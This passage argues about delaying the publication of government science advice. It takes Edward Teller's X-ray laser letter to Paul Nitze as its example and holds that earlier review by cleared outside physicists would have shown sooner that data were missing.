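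Publishing advice after a delay lets advisers speak frankly while a decision is open and still makes them answer for what they said. A five-year delay may be acceptable for advice on interest rates, but it would have been too long for the X-ray laser. Under that rule, Teller's letter to Nitze would have become public at the end of 1989, after the government had paid for the research for most of the decade. Sending the letter promptly to a few cleared physicists outside Livermore would have revealed much sooner that data were missing, without telling the Soviet Union anything.
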